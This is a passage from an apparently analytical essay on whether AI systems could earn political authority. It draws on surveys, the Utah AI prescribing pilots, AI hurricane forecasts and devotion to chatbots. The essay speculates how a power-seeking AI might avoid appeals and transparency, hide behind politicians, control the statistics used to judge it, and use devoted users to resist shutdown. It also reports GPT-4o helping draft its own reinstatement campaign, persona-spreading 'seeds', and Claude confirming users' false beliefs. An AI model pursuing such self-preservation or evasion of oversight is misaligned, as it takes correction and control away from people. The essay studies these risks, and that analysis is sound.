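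Something other than ChatGPT could have caused the change, and opinion may have moved again since 2023. In three of CIP's rounds in 2025, slightly more people agreed each time that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. But the Swiss result still counts against the idea that people accept AI as soon as they see what it can do, because acceptance fell during the months when the technology was improving most visibly.

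We know a fair amount from surveys like these about what people say they would accept from fairly ordinary software, but very little about what they would do if an AI were obviously better at governing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, almost none of which dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly any task. Nearly 60 percent of the studies relied on surveys, and about 12 percent used survey experiments, in which researchers vary what people are told and compare their answers.

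### Accepting a ruler for its results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons to accept a government: it gives citizens a say in its decisions (input legitimacy), or it solves their problems (output legitimacy). He applied this distinction to the European Union, which most citizens influence only indirectly but which can deal with problems that no single country can handle. An AI in charge would be a more extreme case, since it might give citizens no say at all and have to rely entirely on results.

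Acceptance that depends on results is called performance legitimacy, and China has a long history of it. In traditional Chinese thought the emperor ruled by the Mandate of Heaven, which he could lose by ruling badly. Floods and famines were signs that he might be losing it, and a successful rebel could say that Heaven had chosen him instead. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao argued in *The Mandate of Heaven and Performance Legitimation in Historical and Contemporary China* (2009) that China's present government also depends heavily on performance. It wasn't chosen in a competitive election, and few people still believe in its original ideology, so it has to keep delivering growth and order.

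Zhao considers ruling by results unstable. Everyone can check whether a government that promises prosperity has delivered it, and the government is in trouble as soon as it fails. Voters can vote out an elected government that fails and keep the constitution, but if a government that rules by results fails, people may start to ask why it should rule at all.

An AI would face the same danger, perhaps in a worse form. A Communist Party official can appeal to nationalism or the memory of the revolution when the economy slows. An AI that people accepted only because it ran the economy well would have nothing else to appeal to.

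Good results might even give an AI a moral right to direct people, and not just their grudging acceptance, if Raz is right that authority is justified when it helps people act better on reasons they already have. For example, a woman with diabetes whose insulin pump works out her doses already has good reason to keep her blood sugar steady, and the pump does this better than she can. She gets the full benefit only if she stops second-guessing it, because overriding it brings back her own mistakes. In Raz's view, the directives of an authority likewise replace the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed.

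Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Most people would put marriage in this category, even if an AI could choose a better spouse for them. Many seem to put politics there too. At least 45 percent of every demographic group in CIP's ninth round agreed that humans should make the decision because it affects them and not the AI.

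Lechterman thinks philosophers' arguments for democracy give weak grounds for rejecting rule by a competent AI. If democracy is good only because it produces good results, then people ought to hand power to any AI that reliably produces better ones. Others value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whereas a king or an aristocracy places some people above the rest. But an AI isn't a member of society who enjoys privileges at other people's expense, so Lechterman doubts that this objection applies to it. The remaining argument is that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, even good ones. He isn't sure how strong this argument is, and suspects that many people would give up their part in making the laws if doing so greatly reduced injustice.

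The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that knowing better makes someone the boss, as Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Stone and Mittelstadt's point about running a friend's finances is similar. Estlund's distinction fits CIP's figures fairly well, since more than a third of people regard AI as the better expert but about one in 27 wants it in charge.

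Rost also finds a practical problem with Raz's account. People don't have to understand how an authority reasons, but they do have to be able to judge its record. The woman with the pump can do this by measuring her blood sugar. But if an AI reorganised a country's schools according to a plan no human could understand, and said the benefits would appear in 30 years, nobody could tell in the meantime whether it was serving them well. This will happen more often the more an AI's abilities exceed ours, so the AI with the strongest claim to authority under Raz's test might be the one whose claim is hardest for us to check.

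### When researchers vary the AI's role or its competence

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 572 people each judged one of three arrangements: politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, or the two deciding together. People thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, but they rated the shared arrangement just as highly for the fairness of its process and the quality of its results. They tended to see the AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

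Adding an AI to the process made decisions seem only slightly less legitimate, while removing the politicians made them seem much less so. This favors a human who rules by means of AI. It also suggests that an AI with real control would benefit from keeping the politicians in office, since the people in the experiment were judging a description of who decided, which they could not check.

Pickering and colleagues describe a 2023 British experiment in which Horvath and others showed people versions of an AI-based public service that differed in several respects at once. Support rose when the system was accurate and transparent and people could easily appeal, and fell when private companies were involved. Competence therefore helps, but so do transparency and easy appeals, which let people find out about bad decisions and get them reversed. An AI that wanted to hold on to power would have reasons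 to avoid offering those.

People's behaviour can also differ from their opinions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task of the kind soldiers perform, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether the adviser was described as highly competent also made a difference. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a population just getting used to AI may be especially ready to defer to it, whatever people say in surveys about who should rule.

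In its ninth survey round, CIP asked people to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Most respondents therefore had an objection that better performance wouldn't remove.

That objection may not be entirely firm. It isn't clear what would make a prison sentence accurate. A judge could be accurate about whether a burglar will offend again, but there is no answer to look up for how long he deserves to spend in prison, just as the officials of the Work Projects Administration couldn't calculate how to weigh their two goals. Some people may have refused because they didn't accept the premise, and others may have accepted it only for the sake of argument. The remaining 29 percent or so didn't rule out an AI that passes sentence, far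 more than the 3.7 percent who would choose an AI to run their community's affairs.

All these experiments are limited because participants only hear or imagine that an AI is competent, and don't live with the results for years. Two American cases from 2026 come closer to that experience, because in both an AI has been building a record at a real job.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can temporarily suspend particular rules so a company can test an AI. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI can't prescribe anything new or renew controlled drugs.

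The AI is supposed to gain independence in stages. Doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that the AI works mostly by itself. A company called Legion runs a similar programme for psychiatric medicines. Before that programme can move on to monthly samples, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the AI more than 98 percent of the time in the first stage and more than 99 percent in the second.

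In October Utah went further and let an AI write first prescriptions, for acne. The service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. In the last stage, a doctor reviews a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) notes that the AI can choose only among pre-approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

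Utah's programmes are about as close as anyone has come to setting a timetable for an AI to earn legitimacy through performance. After five months, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the prescription renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The AI passed 28 percent of all cases to a doctor, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of those. Doctronic itself reports 97 percent agreement and no harm to patients. Neither agreement rate would meet the standard the state set for Legion to leave the first stage, though the two programmes may measure agreement differently.

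The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) did not accept that results should decide the matter. On 20 April it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members. The members said they had heard about the agreement only after the service was running. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, since a doctor may need to change the dose or may notice a side effect, and that this is why the law requires a doctor's approval.

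The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the state could change or cancel the programme if the AI missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. The profession that had held this authority objected, but the programme continued because the state had the legal power to grant or withhold that authority. An AI in this position needs approval from whoever writes the rules far more than from the people it might replace.

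Some people will let an AI handle their medicine when it is cheap and quick. From January to September, people in a state of about 3.5 million made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to a report by the radio station KUER cited in Nonalgorithmic. But these people weren't giving up much, at least in the early months, because a doctor still approved the result.

Utah measures the AI by how often doctors agree with it, so the test can't show that the AI is better than they are. If it began to spot dangerous drug combinations that doctors missed, its agreement rate would fall. To show that it was better, someone would have to follow the patients and see who stayed healthy, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* schedules most measurements of benefit for the later stages.

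A clean record over a few hundred cases is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If the AI made one serious mistake in every 1,000 renewals, it would still have a 29 percent chance of getting through all 1,250 checked requests without one. Over a million renewals, it would make about a thousand. That hardly matters for acne cream, but it would matter a great deal for an AI that wanted to be trusted with an army, because one bad decision could leave nobody able to correct the AI again.

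### Hurricanes in Florida

Weather forecasting is a much better place for an AI to prove itself, because within a few days everyone knows which forecast was right. In early October 2026, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle. Conventional computer models had at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's AI model had predicted the right stretch of coast from the start, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

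The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and it predicted a week before Isaias formed that it might become a tropical cyclone. The National Hurricane Center, the American agency that issues the official forecasts, has used AI models since June 2025, and this year it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends that its forecasters consult.

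But human specialists still make the forecast. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who runs the centre's operations division, says individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. The specialists decide which models suit a particular storm. They also study live data from aircraft and satellites, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do. He thinks the specialist is now "more important than ever".

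Brown is speaking for his own staff, and his claim could be tested. If the official forecasts were regularly worse than the model's, it would be hard to say what the specialists were adding. For now, the model has influence but not authority. Forecasters who follow it do so after comparing it with other evidence, whereas Weggemans's test for authority is whether people accept advice because of who gives it.

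Utah's AI is on its way to more independence than DeepMind's, even though its ability is less well proven. Part of the reason must be the stakes, since a bad forecast could leave a city in the path of a storm. Money probably explains much of the rest. One forecast serves millions of people, so replacing the few specialists who produce it would save almost nothing. Prescription renewals are numerous, and each one takes some of a doctor's time. If this is right, whether people hand over a decision depends less on an AI's proven ability than on how tedious and expensive the decision is for humans to make. Users of OpenClaw, for example, handed over their email.

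An AI would gain authority over countless small decisions long before anyone offered it a large one, such as whether to go to war. Large decisions are few enough that humans can always keep making them themselves.

### After a visible failure

If Zhao is right, authority earned by good results will not survive bad ones. There is some experimental evidence of this for AI, most of it from a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues. Participants predicted how well students would do on a business course, and could stake money on either a human's forecasts or an algorithm's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst called this algorithm aversion. Pickering and colleagues worry that a parliament could face the same aversion, and suggest presenting AI as an aid to MPs.

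The same researchers later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. This may be another reason shared control does so well in surveys. It also means a small and perhaps pointless right to make changes could help an AI keep people's trust after a mistake.

Human involvement can also protect public trust in an AI. When DeepMind's model reverses its prediction overnight, the public doesn't see the change, because a specialist has already combined the prediction with those of other models. If the official forecast is wrong, people blame the Hurricane Center. If the model's forecasts went directly to the public, people would blame the model, and one missed landfall might undo the trust earned by years of good forecasts.

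Utah reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months, and Doctronic says there have been none since. When a patient does come to harm, she will be much easier to identify than the people who would have run out of medicine without the AI, and she may sue, since the state's waiver leaves patients free to do so. Michelle Mello of Stanford University has pointed out that Doctronic's contract is unclear about how far the company would be accountable, which could make the reaction worse. One such case might end the programme even if the AI had done more good than harm.

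Or it might end only Doctronic. When Cruise lost its licence after a poor safety record, Waymo's driverless cars kept running. People blamed Cruise's cars and went on trusting Waymo's. AI as a whole could survive many failures like this, with better systems replacing faulty ones, much as a democracy survives bad governments.

Failures that nobody can see wouldn't damage an AI's reputation. People can check a hurricane forecast against where the hurricane went, but if an AI sentenced a man to six years when he deserved four, no later event would reveal the mistake. An AI could keep a good reputation in such a job for decades without having earned it. It could do the same if it controlled the statistics people used to judge it, as human governments are often tempted to do.

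An AI that wanted to stay in power would gain nothing from the survival of AI in general. If people can replace it after a failure, as they would an elected government, they still hold the most important power. If they can't, something other than its good results is keeping it in power, even if those results put it there.

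## Observed loyalty and devotion to AI systems

The mutineers from Diest fought at Nieuwpoort before they were paid. An AI with devoted followers might get similar help after a bad year, but one that people accepted only for its results could not count on it. Some people are already devoted to AI systems, and their sacrifices for these systems are better evidence of loyalty than survey answers.

### Hours spent on spiral personas

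In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez describes trying to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic during long conversations with them. She went through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did it by hand because she worried that an AI assistant might sabotage the work.

Cases of psychosis were far less common than cases in which a user announced that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbot had taken on what Lopez calls a spiral persona, a character that claimed to be self-aware and produced mystical writing about spirals and recursion. She found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a sudden increase at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o, the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time.

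A typical user introduced the persona on Reddit with a long, AI-written manifesto. The user's earlier interests then faded from their posts, and the AI wrote more and more of what they published. Some users copied messages back and forth so that two personas could talk. One such conversation switched to base64, an encoding few people can read at sight, so the users were presumably passing on messages they didn't understand. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one user commented, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 follow-up.

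In about 30 percent of cases the user also took on a project. Some tested and shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a spiral persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and about half worked. Others compiled "spores", collections of text that describe one persona in enough detail to recreate it in a different model. Users also founded discussion groups and argued for AI rights, including a right to memory that lasts between conversations.

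Lopez searched for these people, and they had all chosen to post in public, so her figures don't show how common such devotion is. Someone who lost interest in a persona after a week would probably have left no posts for her to find. She thought heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, but her only evidence was their posts. An AI had written many of those posts, so it is also hard to tell what the users themselves believed.

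One reader objected that the users might simply be altruists, since someone who thought a sentient being was in trouble and needed its messages posted would probably post them. The reader compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explain much of the behaviour, but thought many users also acted from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. She thought a relationship could be parasitic even if the person in it meant well.

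The objection also matters for power, because looking after a creature is different from obeying it. Pity can inspire sacrifice, and people have gone to prison for freeing laboratory animals, but these rescuers decide for themselves what the animals need. A charismatic leader's followers, by contrast, believe they have a duty to obey.

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that a pattern of text spreads from user to user, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. Like a virus, the pattern can't do anything by itself but multiplies if it gets its hosts to copy it. A persona might therefore sincerely want peaceful coexistence while the text behind it harms the people who pass it on.

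Douglas expects the harm to depend on how the pattern persists or spreads. A pattern that survives through a long private relationship requires a user who stays well enough to keep coming back, while one that spreads by getting manifestos into the training data of future models no longer requires the user once the manifestos are uploaded. Douglas predicted that a distinct variety would develop for each route, and accepted that it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

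If Douglas is right, sharing a seed is more like forwarding a chain letter than following a leader. Thousands of people may copy a chain letter, but it can't be used to give them new instructions afterward. A persona can give new instructions, though usually only to its own user.

### Money for an artificial performer

Neuro-sama is an animated character whose speech comes from a language model. A British programmer who calls himself Vedal first built it to play a rhythm game, and since December 2022 it has also talked to viewers on the streaming site Twitch, where it has about a million followers. It is openly presented to them as an AI. A paid subscription lasts a month and gets a viewer little more than badges and special emoji, but enough people have bought one to make Vedal the third most-subscribed streamer in the site's history.

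Subscribers' money goes to Vedal, who also controls the character. He appears alongside it, so a subscriber might be paying for the AI, for Vedal or for the jokes between them. Each payment is small, and a subscriber who gets bored can stop paying the next month.

Audiences may be less welcoming when an AI takes over from a person than when, as with Neuro-sama, there was no human performer to replace. In September 2026 the 22-year-old streamer N3on announced an AI version of himself that would broadcast nonstop. *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026) reports that viewers accused him of selling out and that he then claimed it wasn't AI.

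### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts from those first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user said goodbye to "Hugh", their "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid".

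OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse its decision. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The protesters were persistent, averaging about ten posts per account, but the accounts Wu collected amount to fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

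Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned things like trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29 percent appealed to users' rights. Among those that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent asked to keep the model or have it back. These figures are provisional because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model, to sort the posts, and so far one person has rechecked the reasons in a sample of 200.

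Many of the protesters sound more like angry customers than devoted followers. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote one of the users Lai quotes. This user is claiming a right to choose an AI, which doesn't give the AI a right to command anyone. Lai found that 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced" talked about rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language, though only 31 posts used the strongest terms.

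GPT-4o helped write the campaign for its own return. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described receiving quite a few messages asking for the model back, many of which it had clearly written. In CivAI's article, Lopez doubts that the model's success was just luck and warns that future models will know the tactic works. But a chatbot will write a letter to OpenAI for someone who asks, whatever its goals are, so the messages are weak evidence that GPT-4o organised anything.

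量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, eight months after OpenAI retired the model. One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, so that people could keep the model without the company having to run it.

Users now react similarly to the retirement of other products. They called the news "painful" when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). OpenAI also plans to remove an older voice feature on 11 December. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep it, partly because some people rely on it for accessibility. Some of the distress over GPT-4o was probably also about losing something familiar, which users can feel without believing the model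 was exceptional.

### Jobs and relationships

At least one person has lost his job after speaking up for an AI. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, a chatbot his employer Google was developing, was sentient. He also said he had invited a lawyer to talk to LaMDA because it had asked for one. Google dismissed him for breaking its rules on protecting product information. Like the users who campaign for AI rights, Lemoine seems to have been trying to protect an AI.

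Private conversations may give a better idea of how people treat an AI than public posts, which are partly a performance. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In the most extreme cases of deference, users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote that they could not live without it. Such cases made up more than one in 10,000 conversations but far fewer than one in 300. Some were role-play, and the ratings also flagged users who wanted Claude to call them master.

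A few people were harmed by believing Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, and appear to have acted on them by ending relationships or sending hostile messages. Some lost money or got into legal trouble, and most still believed what Claude had told them. In another group of about 50, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. They often regretted it immediately, and some said "It wasn't me" afterwards.

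Conversations that carried a risk of such harm were more likely to show signs of it when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is consistent with devotion making people act, but people whose lives are already going badly may be more likely both to become attached and to act rashly.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A developer that trains its models to win approval could therefore increase people's devotion without meaning to.

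### Whether devoted users would obey

In most of the cases where Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was agreeing with them. Typically, a user brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on it and returned for more confirmation. People may therefore appear to obey an AI when it is following their lead and telling them what they want to hear.

The users who sent messages against their own intuition come closest to meeting Weggemans's test for authority, since they seem to have followed the advice because it came from Claude, and many soon regretted it. The people with spiral personas gave up a lot of time, but Lopez thinks most felt energised and hopeful, so the work may not have felt like a sacrifice. A harder test would be whether followers obeyed an order they hated, such as one to give their savings to strangers.

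Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT assisted suicides and acts of violence. If the allegations are true, a chatbot can have extreme influence over someone in crisis. An AI that could push a few desperate people into terrible acts would be dangerous, but that influence alone would not let it rule, because a ruler needs large numbers of people to obey routinely, for example by paying taxes.

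### Thousands of personas with one follower each

In Weber's account, a charismatic leader's followers all recognise the same person. The users Lopez studied each had a separate AI persona, usually with its own name and history, so they don't share a leader even if one model produces all the personas. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez rejects the word "cult" because the AI systems aren't coordinating and the humans are organising themselves.

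Human users have organized themselves fairly well. Through the #keep4o hashtag, scattered users saw how many others felt as they did, which is how private discontent turns into open protest in Kuran's model, and OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o within days. But these users already wanted the same thing. To get them to support a candidate for mayor, an AI would first have to change many of their minds, and the personas seem better at reflecting their users' opinions than at changing them. Lopez found some personas that opposed the whole spiral ideology, and they appeared only to be copying their users' views.

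### When the company changes the model

About half of the accounts Lopez was following stopped posting about spirals after GPT-4o was first removed. Others had already lost faith, most often because their AI told too blatant a lie. One user who had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious gave up the idea when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged it. These followers left when their AI stopped seeming extraordinary, much as Weber would have expected.

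Some users with spiral personas moved them to another company's model, which suggests that devotion can survive the switch. The #keep4o protesters were less willing to change models. Lai quotes a user who wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu studied were mainly about alternatives.

Loyalty to a particular leader or AI model does not help a successor. The Jacobites supported the exiled Stuart kings for more than half a century after 1688 and made trouble for the rulers who had replaced them. A charismatic leader's authority can pass to a successor through an office. ChatGPT was something like such an office, because it kept its name and its place on people's phones when the model changed, but the users most devoted to the old model refused to accept the new one.

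Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study that set out to test such complaints. If its title is right, a new model can match the old one's empathy without gaining the loyalty of its followers.

So far, people's devotion to AI systems has given those systems some protection but no power to command. User protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months, and if its weights were published, its supporters could run it for as long as they could pay for the computers. Such supporters would be very useful to an AI trying to avoid being shut down, even if they never took orders from it.

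The human owner of a beloved AI can try to direct its followers by changing what it says without asking them, but they may notice and object. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model mid-conversation if the subject was sensitive or emotional, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. About a fifth of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand objected to this or to similar interference with the model's behavior. A politician who bought a popular companion app and had its characters start praising him could expect the same reaction, unless he made the change slowly enough that each user thought their companion had come to favor him on its own.

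## Leaders without a face, a name or a public presence

Some people are devoted to AI systems, but their devotion has so far given the systems no power to command. One possible reason is that an AI has no body, so followers can't see it in person or insist on meeting it. The mutineers at Hamont, by contrast, wanted a person they respected to come and talk to them. Still, some people have influenced or ruled large numbers of others without appearing in public.

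### Satoshi Nakamoto

In October 2008 a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a paper describing bitcoin, an electronic currency. The software followed in January. Readers didn't have to trust the author, because they could study the code and run it themselves.

In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, in a system that should never have more than 21 million. Nakamoto published a corrected program within hours, and enough users installed it to erase the false coins. Nobody could have forced them to install it. They could read the correction themselves, and their own coins would have become worthless without it, so they were not simply obeying Nakamoto.

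Nakamoto stopped posting publicly that December and broke off contact with other developers the following spring. In 2015, during a dispute about how many transactions bitcoin should handle, a message supporting one side came from one of Nakamoto's old email addresses. It had no cryptographic signature to prove who had sent it, many readers doubted that Nakamoto wrote it, and the dispute went on for two more years.

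In 2016 the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright said he was Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. A private demonstration convinced Gavin Andresen, who had taken over the project from Nakamoto, but Andresen's endorsement didn't settle the question. Other developers wanted a public signature made with one of Nakamoto's known keys. Wright never produced one, and in 2024 the High Court in London ruled that he was not Nakamoto.

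### Q

In October 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan falsely wrote that Hillary Clinton's extradition was "already in motion". The user, who signed as Q and claimed to have high-level access to government secrets, posted nearly 5,000 messages over the next three years about Donald Trump's supposed secret war against a ring of child abusers. Many of the messages were cryptic questions. Followers worked out the answers together, so much of what they believed felt like their own discovery.

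Followers identified Q by a code that the message board's software calculated from a password. A matching code suggested that the same person was posting, but it couldn't show that Q worked for the government, and outsiders cracked the password more than once. When Q moved to another board, 8chan, followers relied on its administrators to confirm that the account was genuine, so the administrators could have decided who posted as Q.

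Q influenced many people but had little power to command them. In December 2018 someone asked whether John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in a plane crash in 1999, was still alive, and Q answered no. Three years later hundreds of believers gathered in Dallas anyway to see Kennedy return. Some left their homes and stayed for months with Michael Protzman, a follower of Q who led them in person.

### Angkar

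When the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist rebels, captured Phnom Penh in April 1975, they ordered everyone out of the city in the name of Angkar, "the Organisation". According to Country Studies, a series published by the US Library of Congress, the leaders hid their identities from non-members until 1977. The head of state, Khieu Samphan, was a front for Saloth Sar, who became prime minister in 1976 under the name Pol Pot. Saloth Sar's brother reportedly learned that Sar was Pol Pot from a portrait in a communal dining hall.

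The Communist Party of Kampuchea had at first kept its leaders' identities secret to protect them. In a statement about its years underground, the party explained that its enemies knew a few names, such as Khieu Samphan's, and mistook these men for the real leaders. Its enemies could act only against people they knew about, so most of the leadership worked safely.

Villagers obeyed Angkar, whether or not they thought it had a right to rule, because the officials who spoke for it had guns. A slogan warned that Angkar had as many eyes as a pineapple, and not knowing who belonged to it probably made people more afraid.

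The officials who controlled the troops knew well who Pol Pot was. He had known his inner circle since his student days in Paris, and the party heads of Cambodia's zones kept real control of the regional forces after the army officially came under central command. Some of these forces turned against him. There were at least two attempted coups in 1975, and So Phim, who ran the Eastern Zone, led a revolt in 1978.

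The name Angkar did not protect Pol Pot from people who knew he was behind it. He depended instead on an alliance with Ta Mok, the head of the Southwestern Zone, whose men purged the other zones. The records of one prison, Tuol Sleng, list 6,330 people tortured and executed in 1977 alone. After So Phim's revolt, Pol Pot's forces killed as many as 100,000 people in the Eastern Zone or deported them to near-certain death.

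### Mullah Omar

The founder of the Taliban, Mullah Omar, gained his standing before he disappeared. On 4 April 1996, Islamic scholars in Kandahar gave him the title "commander of the faithful". He appeared before a large crowd in a cloak said to have belonged to the Prophet Muhammad, as Ruttig (2015) recounts in *From Mullah Omar to Mansur*. Ruttig had met Omar in 2000 as a United Nations official and thought he had no charisma. Ruttig suggests that the Taliban needed a pious, simple man because Afghans were tired of charismatic warlords.

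In December 2001, as the American-led invasion drove the Taliban from power, Omar signed a letter handing the leadership to his defence minister and disappeared. For *The Secret Life of Mullah Omar*, the journalist Bette Dam interviewed the bodyguard who lived with him for the next 12 years. According to this account, Omar hid in the Afghan province of Zabul, much of the time about three miles from an American base. Afghan and American officials said he was in Pakistan.

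One messenger connected Omar to the Taliban's leaders in Quetta, Pakistan. He came every three to seven months, when they had a question they couldn't settle. At first he carried cassettes, but after the Pakistanis briefly detained him, he memorised Omar's answers instead. Dam found intense devotion to Omar among fighters who had never seen his photograph or heard his voice.

But Omar gave few orders, and commanders didn't always follow them. In 2007 he recorded a message telling Mansur Dadullah, a commander in Helmand, to free two prisoners. Dadullah beheaded them, though the message may never have reached him. Ruttig explains that local commanders largely chose their own tactics, while Omar's religious title held the movement together. He therefore rarely needed to give orders they might refuse.

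From 2010 Mullah Omar's deputy, Akhtar Mansur, ran the Taliban in his name, according to Osman's *Toward Fragmentation*. Omar died on 23 April 2013. The Taliban later admitted that several members of its leadership council and some religious scholars had agreed to hide his death, RFE/RL reported. Statements in his name continued until July 2015. Ruttig thinks Mansur or his supporters wrote most of them, and Prospect's *Does Mullah Omar's death spell the end for the Taliban* notes that Omar's name gave extra weight to the statements, including one that backed peace talks. In April 2015 the Taliban published a biography of Omar that described him as still in charge.

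When the truth came out that July, three current or former council members publicly rejected Mansur as the new leader. An Afghan police officer told The Independent that the Taliban's district commanders didn't know whose orders to follow. By November, one of the three had declared himself a rival leader, with about 1,000 fighters. But Omar's son and brother had publicly backed Mansur, who had already put loyal men in the top posts. Mansur's opponents also had little money. Osman judged that the splits were far from threatening the movement's survival.

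### Iran's unseen supreme leader

On 28 February 2026 an American-Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and badly wounded his son Mojtaba. Eight days later a clerical assembly appointed Mojtaba to succeed him. By July he had communicated only in writing and had missed his father's funeral, according to AFP's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s absence signals shifting role for Iran leader* (2026). In August Iranian media released undated footage of him, but *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that it showed a meeting from before he took office. In early December the public had still seen no new photograph and heard no recording.

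Mojtaba Khamenei had no large public following or great religious reputation, but he had his family name, a valid appointment and the support of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force. The Straits Times' *How the absence of Iran’s new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026) describes how he had run his father's office and built close ties with the Guards, so the people whose support he most needed already knew him.

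Ordinary Iranians have to take officials' word for Khamenei's condition. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in May that he had spent two and a half hours with the leader, but later said it was "very difficult to communicate with him". *Secret meeting* (Stephen N R, 2026) also relays an unverified claim by the broadcaster Iran International that the two men met in a car too dark for them to see each other, and that Pezeshkian afterwards asked his aides whether the voice was really Khamenei's. *Mojtaba is alive* (Al Bawaba, 2026) reports that a member of parliament has said the leader meets senior officials online.

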